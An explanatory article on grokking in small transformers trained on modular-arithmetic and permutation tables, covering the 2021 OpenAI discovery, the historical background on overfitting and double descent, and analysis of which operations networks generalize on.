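# The discovery of grokking on small algorithmic datasets

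## What researchers believed about memorization and longer training before 2021

In grokking, a neural network first learns to answer every training example correctly while doing no better than chance on new ones. Then, often many thousands of training steps later, it becomes almost perfect on the new ones too. A team at OpenAI reported the effect in 2021 after training small networks to fill in tables of arithmetic. Most people who trained networks at the time would have stopped such a run long before the improvement on new examples, and they had decent reasons for doing so.

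### How training works

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Given an input, such as a photograph or the symbols "3 + 5 =", it produces a probability for each possible answer. Training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the correct answers. The training program takes a small batch of examples with known answers, computes the network's outputs and measures their error with a single number, the loss. For classification, the usual loss is cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, averaged over the batch. The program then uses calculus to compute the gradient, the direction in which small changes to the weights would raise the loss fastest. It moves the weights slightly in the opposite direction, by an amount that depends on a setting called the learning rate, and repeats the process with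 the next batch.

One such update is a step, and one pass through all the training examples is an epoch. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has 50,000 training images, so with batches of 128 an epoch takes 391 steps. If the batch is the entire training set, an epoch is one step.

Accuracy is the share of examples on which the network's most probable answer is correct. It is a coarser measure than the loss, which can get much worse while accuracy stays the same. For example, a network that spreads its probability evenly over ten classes has an accuracy of about 10% and a loss of ln 10, roughly 2.3. A network that is confidently wrong nine times out of ten has the same accuracy but a far higher loss.

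### Overfitting and early stopping

A network is useful only if it generalizes, meaning that it also answers examples outside its training data. To measure this, researchers hold back part of the data as a validation set and never update the weights on it. (Many papers say "test set"; strictly, that is a further portion which researchers leave alone until the end.)

Usually, the training loss and the validation loss fall together at first. Later the training loss keeps falling while the validation loss rises, because the network has begun to fit quirks of its training examples. This is overfitting, and researchers typically end the training there, as Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?* explains. In this practice, called early stopping, they check the validation loss at intervals, stop when it no longer improves, and keep the best weights so far. They do this partly because later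 weights do worse on new data and partly to save computation. *When and how epochwise double descent happens* (2021) notes that good solutions often appear well before the training loss reaches its minimum, and further computation after that point may improve the model very little.

The practice rested on an older statistical idea, the bias–variance trade-off. A model that is too simple misses real structure in the data, and one that is too flexible fits the noise, so error on new data falls and then rises as models become more flexible. Textbooks therefore taught that a model with zero training error has overfitted and will usually generalize badly. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2019), in *Reconciling modern machine-learning practice and the classical bias–variance trade-off*, called this "a view still widely accepted", although their own results went against it.

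### Weight decay, Adam and AdamW

Early stopping is one form of regularization, the general name for measures against overfitting. Another is weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small proportion at each step:

w ← (1 − ηλ)w − η·update

Here w is a weight, η the learning rate and λ the strength of the decay. With η = 0.001 and λ = 1, the decay removes a thousandth of every weight at each step, and a weight that received no other update would fall to about 37% of its size in 1,000 steps. A weight stays large only if updates from the training examples continue to offset the decay. Researchers hoped that a network with small weights would compute a simpler function, and that simpler functions would work better on new data.

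In plain gradient descent the "update" is the gradient itself. Adam, an optimizer that Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba introduced in 2014, keeps two running averages for each weight, m for its recent gradients and v for their squares, and uses

update = m / (√v + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. (Adam also corrects both averages for their start at zero, which matters mainly in the early steps.) The division lets a weight with small but steady gradients move about as fast as one with large gradients. It also interferes with weight decay. If the decay enters as a penalty in the loss, it passes through the same division, and the weights with the largest recent gradients shrink least. Ilya Loshchilov and Frank Hutter proposed in 2017 to apply the shrinkage separately, exactly as in the first formula, and this version is AdamW.

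### Arithmetic as a task for networks

Modular arithmetic works like arithmetic on a clock. Two hours after eleven o'clock is one o'clock, so 11 + 2 = 1 modulo 12. To add modulo 12, one adds as usual, divides by 12 and keeps the remainder. Subtraction and multiplication work the same way, and the modulus can be any positive whole number. Modulo 97, for example, 60 + 50 is 13, because 110 exceeds 97 by 13. In division, a/b is the whole number c, smaller than the modulus, for which c × b gives a. Modulo 7, 3/5 is 2, because 2 × 5 = 10, which leaves a remainder of 3. When the modulus is prime, as 97 is, exactly one such c exists for every b other than zero.

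The full addition table modulo 97 has 97 × 97 = 9,409 entries. Each of the 97 results appears equally often, so a blind guess is right about 1% of the time. The table contains no noise, so anyone who has worked out the rule can fill in every blank.

Researchers had trained networks on arithmetic for years before 2021, but mostly with programs that could generate unlimited training examples. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) list the standard exercises in *Grokking*, the paper on the OpenAI discovery: copying, reversing and sorting random sequences, and adding numbers of several digits. Researchers often tested whether a network could handle longer inputs than it had trained on. In one such test, a network trained on multiplying 20-digit binary numbers was tested on 200-digit ones. A network has little chance to memorize when it keeps getting new examples, so these experiments did not measure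 the gap between training and validation accuracy. Some researchers did study how many examples an algorithmic task requires, but according to Power and colleagues they concentrated on the choice of architecture. Others used limited data but reported only a final score for each method, which does not show what happens after a network has memorized its training set.

### Networks that fit random labels

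The best evidence on memorization came from image classification. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained several common types of network on images with randomly assigned labels. The labels had no relation to the images, so the networks could fit them only by memorizing them, and they did. On CIFAR-10 with random labels, a small version of the Inception network, with about 1.6 million weights, reached 100% training accuracy and 9.78% test accuracy, which is chance level. With the true labels and the same settings, it reached 100% training accuracy and 85.75% test accuracy.

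Training accuracy was identical in the two cases, so it could not be used to tell which network had learned something. Zhang and colleagues kept the same optimizer settings for the random labels, and training time grew only by a small constant factor. On ImageNet, a collection of more than a million images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network matched 95.2% of the random labels.

"Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization" also compared networks trained with and without common forms of regularization. On CIFAR-10, adding weight decay to the Inception network raised test accuracy only from 85.75% to 86.03%, and the network could still fit random labels with weight decay on. The paper concluded that explicit regularization may help but is "neither necessary nor by itself sufficient" for good generalization. An unregularized network on ImageNet reached a best test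 accuracy of 63.16% during training but finished at 59.80%, so stopping at the right moment could have gained about three points. Early stopping showed no benefit on CIFAR-10.

A network that fit its training data perfectly could thus generalize well or not at all. Networks trained on random labels showed pure memorization, with 100% accuracy on the training set and chance accuracy on all other data. Further training could not have helped them, because the labels contained no rule to learn.

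### Double descent

Belkin and colleagues, whose preprint appeared in 2018, offered a way to reconcile such results with the textbook U. They increased the size of a model well past the interpolation threshold, the point at which it can just fit all its training data. In one experiment they trained a simple model with an adjustable number of features on 10,000 images of handwritten digits. The test error followed the U at first, then peaked when the number of features equalled the number of images, where the model had no predictive ability. With still more features the error fell again, to below its earlier minimum. They named this curve double descent. Their explanation is that at the threshold the fitted curve has to bend sharply to pass through every data point, while a much larger model can fit the same points in many ways, and the fitting procedure they used favours the smoother ones.

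*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) traces double descent back about three decades, to work by Manfred Opper, and points out that linear models show it too. Belkin and colleagues suggested several reasons why it had gone largely unnoticed. One was early stopping, because people who end training when the validation error stops improving rarely see the error peak, let alone fall again.

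That work put model size on the horizontal axis. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, put training time there instead. They defined the effective model complexity of a training procedure as the largest number of examples it can fit with an average training error of at most ε, and in practice set ε to 0.1. Longer training raises this number. While it is well below the size of the training set, more training lowers the test error. When the two are about equal, more training can raise the test error, and once the complexity is well above the size of the training set, more training lowers it again. "Training longer can correct overfitting", they wrote. A large enough network goes through all three stages in a single run. They observed this in a ResNet18 image network trained on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs, or about 1.6 million steps, with random labels on 20% of the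 images. The test error fell, rose as the network came close to fitting all the training data, and then fell again.

That sentence is the nearest thing to a forecast of grokking in the literature of the time, but the evidence for it was narrow. In their summary of experiments, the second descent over training time appears only when the training data contains wrong labels, and in none of the cases they tested with clean labels. Networks of medium size, which could only just fit the data, followed the ordinary U-shaped curve and did best with early stopping. The curve begins with a descent, so these networks had learned something useful about unseen images before they got worse. Power and colleagues later wrote that practitioners considered a double descent of the validation loss unusual.

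### Two earlier cases of late improvement

Some people had seen networks improve with long training. In his blog post *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2019) wrote that people are tempted to stop training when the validation loss seems to level off, but that in his experience networks keep improving for an "unintuitively long time". He once accidentally left a model training over the winter break, and when he returned in January it was state of the art. The *'grokking (NN)' directory*, an online bibliography of grokking research, now lists the post.

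Karpathy's anecdote is weak evidence because he named no task or dataset and gave no accuracy figures. The model presumably performed well even before it improved, since his advice concerned a validation loss that had leveled off and appeared among tips for getting the last gains from a network that already works. In the same post, he also recommended early stopping "to catch your model just as it's about to overfit".

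The other case is a learning curve that Power and colleagues themselves called "grok-like", from the 2015 paper *Adding Gradient Noise Improves Learning for Very Deep Networks*. In that paper, Neelakantan, Vilnis and colleagues added random noise to the gradient at every training step and reduced the amount as training went on. They tried this on several notoriously hard-to-train networks, including Neural Programmer, which uses built-in arithmetic and logic operations to answer questions about tables of numbers. On the simplest version of its task, 1 of 216 runs reached 100% test accuracy without the noise, and 9 of 216 did with it. Power and colleagues did not specify which curve they meant, but it is probably a plot of Neural Programmer on tables with five columns.

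They set the precedent aside because they attributed it to optimization difficulty. When a network has that problem, its training loss stays high until something, such as added noise, helps the network make progress. Validation accuracy can then rise because the network has finally learned the task. The experiments of Neelakantan and colleagues support this reading. Adding noise often lowered the training error itself, and a 20-layer network whose weights all started at zero failed to learn without noise but reached up to 94.5% test accuracy with it. A network that already answers every training example correctly does not have this difficulty.

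### What a practitioner would have predicted in 2020

In 2020, a researcher who saw a network with 100% training accuracy and chance-level validation accuracy would probably have expected no benefit from another hundred thousand training steps. When the training loss is near zero, the gradient is too, so the examples give the weights little further direction. The closest published match was the random-label experiment, which produced the same two accuracies and suggested that either the data had no pattern or the network had missed it. Nakkiran and colleagues had given some reason to keep training, but only for noisy data and for networks that had at one point done better than chance.

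Researchers would therefore have expected validation accuracy to stay at chance throughout the run, with validation loss perhaps rising slowly. An early-stopping rule would probably have ended the run already. Karpathy warned that a faulty training setup usually fails silently, so a careful practitioner might first have looked for a bug, such as scrambled labels. They might then have turned to his list of remedies for overfitting, which begins with collecting more real data and later includes stronger weight decay.

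## The accidental discovery at OpenAI and the run that was published

The OpenAI researchers who discovered grokking were trying to teach networks to do mathematics. Their networks repeatedly reached 100% accuracy on the training equations but failed on new ones. Normally the researchers would have ended such a run. According to several later accounts, they made the discovery because someone left a run going by mistake, though the accounts differ on who did so and how it happened.

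### The forgotten run

The fullest account from inside the team comes from Alethea Power, the paper's first author, who gave a short talk at a recruiting dinner in OpenAI's San Francisco office in September 2022. In the transcript, published as Girl Geek X's *OpenAI Lightning Talks (Video + Transcript)* (2022), Power recalls that a male coworker was running one of these experiments when he "went on vacation and forgot to stop it". When he came back a week later, the network had learned the task. The team then reproduced the effect many times on a wide variety of tasks, using two independently written implementations. The second implementation was a useful check because a result like this looks at first like a programming error, such as validation equations leaking into the training data, and two separately written programs are unlikely to contain the same error.

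Quanta Magazine retold the story from this talk and added that automatic testing had alerted the rest of the team to the unexpected accuracy. If so, his colleagues may have known about the result before he returned.

MIT Technology Review's *Large language models can do jaw-dropping things. But nobody knows exactly why* (2024) gives another version. Yuri Burda and Harri Edwards wanted to find out how many sums a network must train on before it can add any two numbers. Their networks memorized the sums but failed on new ones. The pair then accidentally left some of the experiments running for days rather than hours, and found when they returned that these had worked. They teamed up with colleagues to study the effect. The article does not mention a vacation. Communications of the ACM's *Training Neural Networks to Grok* also says the team left a model training by accident, but does not name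 anyone.

The accounts are compatible, because a week fits "days rather than hours" and Power's coworker could have been Burda or Edwards, although no public source makes that connection. Both main sources have weaknesses. Power worked with the person concerned, but told the story more than a year after the first publication, in a talk meant to encourage job applicants to keep trying. MIT Technology Review names the two men but quotes neither. Its March 2024 article places the experiments "two years ago", although the result had been public for almost three years by then.

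Power and colleagues did not mention an accident in their paper, so it does not settle the matter. In the forum thread *Who discovered grokking and why is the name hard to find?*, someone who had heard the vacation story in a video tried to identify the researcher. They could not tell whether he was one of the paper's five authors, and pointed out that the word "vacation" does not appear in the paper. No public account seems to name him.

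The paper fits the magazine's description of the researchers' original aim. In their abstract, Power and colleagues proposed small algorithmic datasets for studying data efficiency, memorization and speed of learning, and described grokking as happening "in some situations". The abstract might read this way if the researchers had set out to learn how many examples a network needs and come across the delay along the way.

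The forgotten network's task is also unclear. MIT Technology Review reported that it was learning to add two numbers, while Power spoke of "addition or division or S5 composition or whichever task" the team had set. (S5 is the group of all 120 orderings of five objects.) The team's main published example was a division task, and no source links it to the forgotten run. It probably came from a later, deliberate run, given how often the team repeated the experiment.

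### Publication in 2021 and 2022

The team first presented the result at a workshop on mathematical reasoning at the 2021 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major machine-learning conference. The workshop took place on Friday 7 May, according to ICLR's page *The Role of Mathematical Reasoning in General Artificial Intelligence*. The five authors were Power, Burda, Edwards, Igor Babuschkin and Vedant Misra, all at OpenAI. Power is listed first on the paper, but Edwards is first in the workshop's own list, Math-AI's *Accepted Papers*, a difference that is at most a weak hint about who began the work.

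No source dates the accident, but it happened before 12 April 2021, when final versions were due according to Math-AI's *Call for Papers* (2021). Power joined OpenAI's training programme about three weeks before the pandemic began, later moved to the mathematics team, and released the paper about a year after that move. If Power was already on the team when the coworker went on vacation, as the talk implies, the vacation began between 2020 and early April 2021.

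The organizers limited papers to four pages plus appendices, which reviewers did not have to read. They recommended using the appendices only for minor details such as training settings, and Power and colleagues put theirs there. But the length of the delay in this paper depends heavily on those settings, so someone who read only the main text could easily mistake the most striking curve for the normal one.

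On 7 May 2021, the day of the workshop, a researcher remarked on the "grokking" paper and its figure in a discussion among users of Lean, a program for checking mathematical proofs. The discussion is preserved in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2021). The team posted the paper to arXiv, a public server for research papers, on 6 January 2022. Many people cite only this version, so the discovery is often misdated to 2022. Quanta Magazine, for example, writes that the OpenAI researchers reported it in January 2022, eight months after the workshop.

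### The name

Robert Heinlein coined "grok" as a Martian word in his 1961 science-fiction novel *Stranger in a Strange Land*. In the talk, Power defined it as understanding something so thoroughly that "the observer becomes a part of the observed". Programmers had long used it more casually to mean understanding something well.

Power thought the name had turned out to suit these networks. In his words, a network that had learned addition modulo 97 "became the knowledge it was trying to get". When the team examined this network, they found that it had arranged the numbers in a circle, like the hours on a clock. The team had not given the network any order for the numbers, circular or otherwise. Quanta Magazine explains that the network represents each number as a point in a space of many dimensions, and that the circle appeared when the researchers projected those points onto a plane.

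Heinlein's word "grok" means to understand deeply, but the accuracy curves show only a late rise in validation accuracy, which a network could in principle achieve without deep understanding. The circle is separate evidence about how the network represents numbers. Some researchers have since used "grokking" for the delay itself and "de-grokking" for getting a network to generalize without the delay. This usage nearly reverses Heinlein's meaning.

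### Equations made of arbitrary symbols

Power and colleagues took all their data from operation tables. An operation table lists every equation a ∘ b = c for one operation ∘ on a finite set of symbols. They wrote each equation as a sequence of five tokens, the units the network reads: a, ∘, b, = and c. In division modulo 97, for example, 3/5 is 20, because 20 × 5 = 100, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 97. The network receives the first four tokens, "3 ∘ 5 =", and has to predict the fifth, 20.

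The number tokens are arbitrary labels. The network gets no decimal digits, so nothing about the token for 20 indicates that it comes after 19 or that it is even. The network can learn about a token only from the equations in which it occurs, and Power and colleagues compared the task to solving a Sudoku. Ordinary notation provides many clues that these labels lack. In a decimal sum, for instance, the last digits of the two numbers determine the last digit of the answer, so a network could get part of the answer right without being able to add.

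The team then randomly assigned a chosen share of the equations, called the training fraction, to the training set and the rest to the validation set. Almost every symbol therefore occurs many times in both sets. In the division table modulo 97, with a training fraction of 50%, each number other than zero appears in roughly 145 training equations, about a third of them as the dividend, a third as the divisor and a third as the result. The held-out equations are gaps in a table whose other entries the network has trained on. Filling these gaps is easier than applying a rule to numbers longer than those in training, but a network that has only memorized its training equations still cannot do it.

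A finite table also lets researchers measure accuracy exactly. The training and validation sets together contain every equation, so a network that is perfect on both has completed the table. In image classification, a validation set is only a sample of endlessly many possible photographs, so accuracy on it is an estimate.

### The network and its default settings

The team used a small transformer, the type of network used in large language models. The networks in the published experiments shared only this architecture with language models and were trained only on equations, although MIT Technology Review calls the networks in its story language models.

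The transformer first turns each token into an embedding, a list of 128 numbers that training adjusts along with the other weights. The lists then pass through two layers. In each layer, an attention step combines information for each position by taking weighted averages of the lists at that position and earlier ones. Four "heads" compute different averages in parallel, so one could carry information about the dividend and another about the divisor. A small conventional network then transforms the list at each position separately. After the second layer, the transformer converts the list at the equals sign into a probability for each possible answer. Power and colleagues calculated loss and accuracy on the answer alone.

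The network has about 400,000 weights, not counting the embeddings. In the standard design, each layer has 4 × 128² weights for attention and 8 × 128² for the feed-forward network after it. That is 196,608 weights per layer and 393,216 for both layers.

The network is tiny beside GPT-3, the language model with 175 billion weights that OpenAI released in 2020, but it is large for the task. The training set, half of the division table, contains 4,656 equations, so the network has more than 80 weights for each one. Recording which of 97 possible answers is correct takes log₂ 97, or about 6.6 bits, so a complete list of the training answers would fit into about 31,000 bits, or less than four kilobytes. The network could easily store its whole training set, so its size did not force it to learn a rule.

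For most experiments, Power and colleagues trained the network with AdamW, using a weight decay of 1 and a learning rate that rose to 0.001 over the first 10 steps. They set the constants for Adam's two running averages to 0.9 and 0.98, so the average of recent gradients covered roughly the last 10 steps and the average of their squares roughly the last 50. Each batch contained 512 equations, or half of the training set if that was smaller. Training lasted at most 100,000 steps, and a network that still failed on the validation set by then counted as not having generalized.

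### Division modulo 97

The paper's best-known plot comes from division modulo 97. The dividend can be any of the 97 numbers, and the divisor can be any of them except zero, so the table has 97 × 96 = 9,312 equations. Half of them, 4,656, went into the training set. With 512 equations per batch, an epoch takes about 9 steps. As in the addition table, a blind guess is right about 1% of the time.

Training accuracy was close to perfect before step 1,000, after roughly 100 passes through the training set. Validation accuracy showed little improvement until about step 100,000, after some 11,000 passes. It then climbed close to perfect near step 1,000,000, after about 110,000 passes, with no new equations added to the training set.

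Power and colleagues put the gap at a factor of 1,000, which, on these round figures, fits the end of the rise in validation accuracy better than its start. Validation accuracy began to rise after at least 100 times as many steps as the network had needed to memorize its training set, and it was nearly perfect after about 1,000 times as many. The network reached near-perfect validation accuracy almost a million steps after it reached near-perfect training accuracy.

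Power and colleagues departed from their default settings for this run, training with Adam and no weight decay to show how late generalization can begin. The curve is often the first picture of grokking that a reader sees, but it shows a deliberately extreme case. The run also needed ten times the 100,000 steps used in most of their experiments. If the team had stopped it at 100,000, they would have recorded a network that memorized half the table and learned nothing about the other half.

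The lack of weight decay also makes the result harder to explain, because weight decay would have kept changing the network after memorization. The weights could still change without it. The training loss was small but not zero, so some gradient remained. Adam divides by the size of recent gradients, so if all of a weight's gradients become a thousand times smaller, its updates stay about as large as before, at least until the constant ε begins to matter. Each batch also contained a different selection of equations, so the direction of the updates varied from step to step. These facts explain how the network could keep changing for a million steps, but not why it learned to divide.

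### The loss curves

Validation accuracy was almost flat between steps 1,000 and 100,000, while validation loss kept rising. The loss had begun to rise at about step 100, when the network had been through the training set only 11 times and was still memorizing it. At about step 100,000, the loss started to fall as validation accuracy began to climb.

The loss can rise in this way because a confident wrong answer adds more to it than a hesitant one. Assigning equal probability to all 97 answers would give a loss of about 4.6, while assigning the correct answer a probability of one in a million would give 13.8. A network that has memorized its training equations can still lower its training loss slightly by pushing the probabilities of their correct answers closer to 1. As it does so, it tends to become more confident on the held-out equations too, where nearly all its answers are wrong.

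Judged by its validation loss, the network seemed to get worse for almost all of the first 100,000 steps. Power said of such runs that the network "just kept getting worse and worse". An early-stopping rule would have kept the weights from around step 100, where the validation loss was lowest, and stopped the run before the network completed the table.

Power and colleagues acknowledged that a validation loss that falls, rises and falls again has the shape of double descent, but they thought that the two effects "might be distinct", partly because of their timing. In double descent, the error is worst around the point where the network can only just fit its training data. The network in the division run passed that point before step 1,000, and its validation loss kept rising for about 99,000 more steps. In some of the team's experiments, the second descent began tens of thousands of epochs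 after the training loss first became very small.

Their other reason was that validation accuracy in grokking stayed near chance and then rose, whereas in the image experiments of Nakkiran and colleagues the error rate fell, rose and fell again.

The argument from timing is the stronger of the two. A network that only memorizes has a validation accuracy of about 1% on this task, so its accuracy had almost no room to fall, and the absence of a dip is weak evidence on whether the underlying process is the same. Lauro Langosco of the University of Cambridge and his colleagues reject the distinction altogether. MIT Technology Review reports that they presented a paper at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, claiming that grokking and double descent are aspects of one phenomenon. "You eyeball them and they look kind of similar," Langosco told the magazine, and he believes that a good explanation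 should cover both.

### The logarithmic time axis

Most descriptions of grokking make it sound abrupt. Power spoke of an "aha" moment, and both MIT Technology Review and Communications of the ACM compared it to a lightbulb. The published plot of the division run gives the same impression, since validation accuracy stays flat along the bottom until it rises sharply near the right-hand edge.

Much of that steepness comes from the logarithmic horizontal axis. Every tenfold increase takes up the same width, so the 900 steps between 100 and 1,000 get as much room as the 900,000 steps between 100,000 and 1,000,000. The table below divides the run at the round numbers given earlier and compares each stage's width on a linear axis with its width on a logarithmic axis starting at step 1.

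| Stage of the division run | Steps | Share of a linear axis | Share of a logarithmic axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training accuracy rises to near perfect | 1 to 1,000 | 0.1% | 50% |
| Validation accuracy stays near chance | 1,000 to 100,000 | 9.9% | 33% |
| Validation accuracy rises to near perfect | 100,000 to 1,000,000 | 90% | 17% |

On a linear plot ten centimetres wide, the network would finish memorizing within the first tenth of a millimetre. Validation accuracy would stay flat for about one centimetre and rise over the other nine. These proportions are approximate, because the round numbers mark only when improvement first became visible and when it was nearly complete, and the steepest part of the climb may have been much shorter. Even so, the network took hundreds of thousands of steps to go from chance to near-perfect validation accuracy, several times as many as it had taken before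 the improvement began.

The team had good reason to use a logarithmic axis, because on a linear one the training curve would be a vertical line at the left edge and readers could not see how it rose. But the steep rise on the plot is no evidence that anything sudden happened inside this network. Some other runs show a rapid rise even on a linear axis, most often when training includes weight decay.

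### Where long delays occurred

Power and colleagues found such delays typical of all the operations they studied, but only when the training fraction was close to the smallest at which the network still generalized within the optimization budget. When the network trained on more of the table, training and validation accuracy rose closer together. Someone returning to a forgotten run that used a large share of the table would probably have seen nothing surprising.

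According to MIT Technology Review, Burda and Edwards wanted to find the smallest number of examples from which a network could learn to add. If so, they would have trained many networks near that limit, where the delays are longest, which makes the accident less of a coincidence than it first appears.

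## Which operations the networks learned and which they only memorized

Power and colleagues trained their network on about a dozen operations, including division modulo 97. The network learned to complete many of the tables when it was trained on a large enough share of the equations, but for some operations it only memorized the training equations.

### The operations

Power and colleagues list nine operations on the numbers modulo 97 in their appendix. Three are the ordinary arithmetic operations x + y, x − y and x/y, and five are the polynomials x² + y², x² + xy + y², x² + xy + y² + x, x³ + xy, and x³ + xy² + y. The ninth is x/y if y is odd and x − y if y is even. With x = 60, y = 5 gives 60/5 = 12 and y = 4 gives 60 − 4 = 56. Since the network receives only arbitrary symbols, it must also learn which ones stand for odd numbers. The paper also reports results for multiplication, which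 the appendix does not list.

The other operations use S5, the 120 ways to reorder five objects. The simplest, x · y, applies one reordering after another, and its table has 120 × 120 = 14,400 equations. The order matters, just as swapping two cards and then moving the top card to the bottom can give a different result from doing those steps in reverse. The team also tried longer products such as x · y · x.

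### Symmetric operations needed less data

For each operation, Power and colleagues trained networks on different fractions of the table, with three runs per fraction. They averaged the best validation accuracy each run reached within 100,000 steps and plotted it against the training fraction. These data efficiency curves show that networks generally needed a larger share of the table for more complicated and less symmetrical operations.

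An operation is symmetric if swapping x and y leaves the answer unchanged. The symmetric operations x + y, x × y, x² + y² and x² + xy + y² tended to need less data than similar asymmetric operations, such as x − y, x/y and x² + xy + y² + x. Power and colleagues suggested that this depends partly on the architecture. A transformer receives each token's position separately from the token itself, so it can learn a symmetric operation by ignoring the positions.

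The architecture can affect whether subtraction is harder to learn than addition. Some later researchers used simple networks with separate weights for the first and second number. In such a network, x − y is x + y with the symbols for the second number renamed, so subtraction should be exactly as hard as addition. The transformer uses the same embedding for a number in both places, so the symbols for the second number can't be renamed separately.

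Symmetry can also inflate validation accuracy. Power and colleagues treated a + b and b + a as separate equations when they split the data at random. If a + b is held out, the chance that b + a is in the training set equals the training fraction. With half the equations used for training, a network that memorized them and learned only that order does not matter would therefore score about 50% on the validation set without having learned to add.

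Other symmetries can raise the score further. In x² + y², changing the sign of either number also leaves the answer unchanged, so most equations belong to a group of eight with the same answer. With a training fraction of 30%, there is a 1 − 0.7⁷, or about 92%, chance that the training set includes at least one of the other seven. A network could score above 90% by recognizing which equations belong to the same group, without being able to calculate sums of squares.

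Symmetric operations have an advantage at any given training fraction, because a network that has seen a + b can answer b + a by ignoring the order. At a training fraction of 30%, the training set contains at least one of a + b and b + a for about 51% of pairs of different numbers. This makes the middle of a data efficiency curve hard to interpret, but it cannot by itself explain grokking, because near-perfect validation accuracy also requires answering pairs that were not seen in either order. Putting both orders on the same side of the split would make the comparison with subtraction fairer.

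### Multiplication is addition with the symbols renamed

Multiplication and addition are almost the same task for this network. If the modulus p is prime, multiplying the non-zero numbers modulo p is the same as adding modulo p − 1 with the numbers relabeled.

The renaming uses a primitive root, a number whose powers run through all the non-zero numbers. Modulo 7, 3 is a primitive root. Its powers, starting with 3⁰, are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, after which they repeat. Each non-zero number can therefore be renamed as the exponent that produces it:

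| Number modulo 7 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent of 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 |

Multiplying two powers of 3 adds their exponents, and because the powers repeat after six steps modulo 7, the exponents add modulo 6. For example, 2 and 4 have exponents 2 and 4, which add to 0 modulo 6. That is the exponent of 1, so 2 × 4 = 1 modulo 7. Similarly, 5 and 6 have exponents 5 and 3, so 5 × 6 = 2 becomes 5 + 3 = 2 modulo 6. Division subtracts the exponents, so 3/5 = 2 becomes 1 − 5 = 2 modulo 6.

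Modulo a prime, a multiplication table without zeros is an addition table with the symbols renamed. A person would notice the renaming because they already know what 2 and 4 mean. The network starts with random weights for every symbol, all drawn in the same way, so the names make no difference to its training. With the same settings, the two tables should on average take equally long to learn. Power and colleagues found that x − y and x/y did need about the same amount of data.

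Zero does not fit the scheme, because it is not a power of anything else. The full multiplication table modulo 97 contains 193 equations with a zero in them, about 2% of the total. The other 9,216 form an addition table modulo 96.

### A 2026 result that seems to contradict this

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, report that multiplication modulo 97 took much longer to generalize than addition. They trained a one-layer transformer on half of each table, with AdamW and a weight decay of 1. They measured the delay from 99% training accuracy to 99% validation accuracy, and give 3,320 steps for multiplication against 960 for addition, a factor of about 3.5. The gap also appeared at three smaller moduli. (The addition figures in this table come from a separate set of runs with different moduli, which gave 950 steps at 97.)

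| Modulus | Delay for addition | Delay for multiplication | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53 | 2,086 | 4,280 | 2,194 |
| 67 | 1,715 | 4,040 | 2,325 |
| 89 | 1,328 | 3,440 | 2,112 |
| 97 | 950 | 3,320 | 2,370 |

Truong and colleagues attribute the longer delays to the "richer combinatorial structure" of multiplication tables, which they think takes more parameters to memorize. But apart from the zeros, a multiplication table has the same structure as an addition table. Their networks also memorized multiplication modulo 97 slightly faster than addition, in about 600 steps compared with about 740.

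Their own formula does not explain the gap either. It makes the delay proportional to the logarithm of the squared size of all the weights at memorization divided by their squared size after generalization. At modulus 97, this logarithm is about 3.2 for multiplication and 2.6 for addition. The formula therefore predicts a delay about a fifth longer for multiplication, far less than the observed three and a half times as long.

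The equivalence may not apply to this setup, because the paper does not state whether the multiplication tables included zero. If they did, a network that failed on the zeros but answered everything else correctly would score about 98% on validation, just below the 99% threshold. But "anything times zero is zero" is an easy rule, so it is hard to see why learning it would take another 2,000 steps. Zeros are also almost twice as common in the table modulo 53 as in the one modulo 97, yet the difference in delay is about the same.

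A difference in the code seems more likely. Truong and colleagues added a token for the equals sign in 50 later addition runs, and the squared size of the weights at memorization rose from about 3,700 to 5,600. They do not specify the input format for multiplication, where the figure was about 9,600. The roughly constant difference of 2,100 to 2,400 steps at every modulus would also fit a fixed difference in setup, although four moduli are a small sample.

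Another possibility is that addition modulo 96 is slower to grok than addition modulo 97, because 96 has many divisors and 97 is prime. The addition runs used only prime moduli, so the paper offers no evidence on this. Running the same program on addition modulo 96 and on multiplication modulo 97 without zeros would settle the question. Until someone does this, the factor of 3.5 is poor evidence that multiplication is harder to grok.

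### The polynomial that never generalized

Power and colleagues saw no generalization on x³ + xy² + y modulo 97 within their optimization budget at any training fraction up to 95%. At 95%, the network trained on more than 8,900 equations and had fewer than 500 left to predict. It memorized the training equations but found no pattern that helped with the rest. The team gave this polynomial as one example of several failures.

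The failure does not seem to be specific to transformers. In *Grokking modular arithmetic*, Gromov (2023) trained a much simpler two-layer network without attention, and it also failed to generalize on the same polynomial, even with more than 90% of the table. He also pointed out that learnable tables are rare. Each of the 9,409 entries has 97 possible answers, so there are 97⁹⁴⁰⁹ possible tables, and nearly all of them are random, with no rule to discover.

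Gromov had a formula for weights that solve one large family of operations without any training. These operations have the form h(g₁(x) + g₂(y)), where h is invertible. One example is x² + y², where g₁ and g₂ square their inputs and h leaves the sum unchanged. Training produced approximately the same weights. His network also learned products of the form g₁(x) × g₂(y), for which he had no such formula. Other operations that combined addition and multiplication required more data and training time, and on some of them the network never reached 100% validation accuracy.

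*Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) used the renaming argument to supply the missing formula for multiplication, treating zero as a special case. The paper's hypothesis is that ordinary training succeeds on polynomials of the form h(g₁(x) + g₂(y)), whether or not h can be undone. Multiplication fits this form because g₁ and g₂ can replace each number with its exponent, and h can turn the sum of the exponents back into a number. The paper reports a clear difference in validation accuracy between polynomials that have this form and those that do not. The polynomial x³ + xy² + y does not. When x = 0, it equals y, so the 97 values of y give 97 different answers. In an operation of this form, changing x only shifts the number that goes into h, so every other x would also have to give 97 different answers. But when x = 1, y = 0 and y = 96 both give 1. The hypothesis is unproven, and its extension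 from two-layer networks to transformers is a conjecture.

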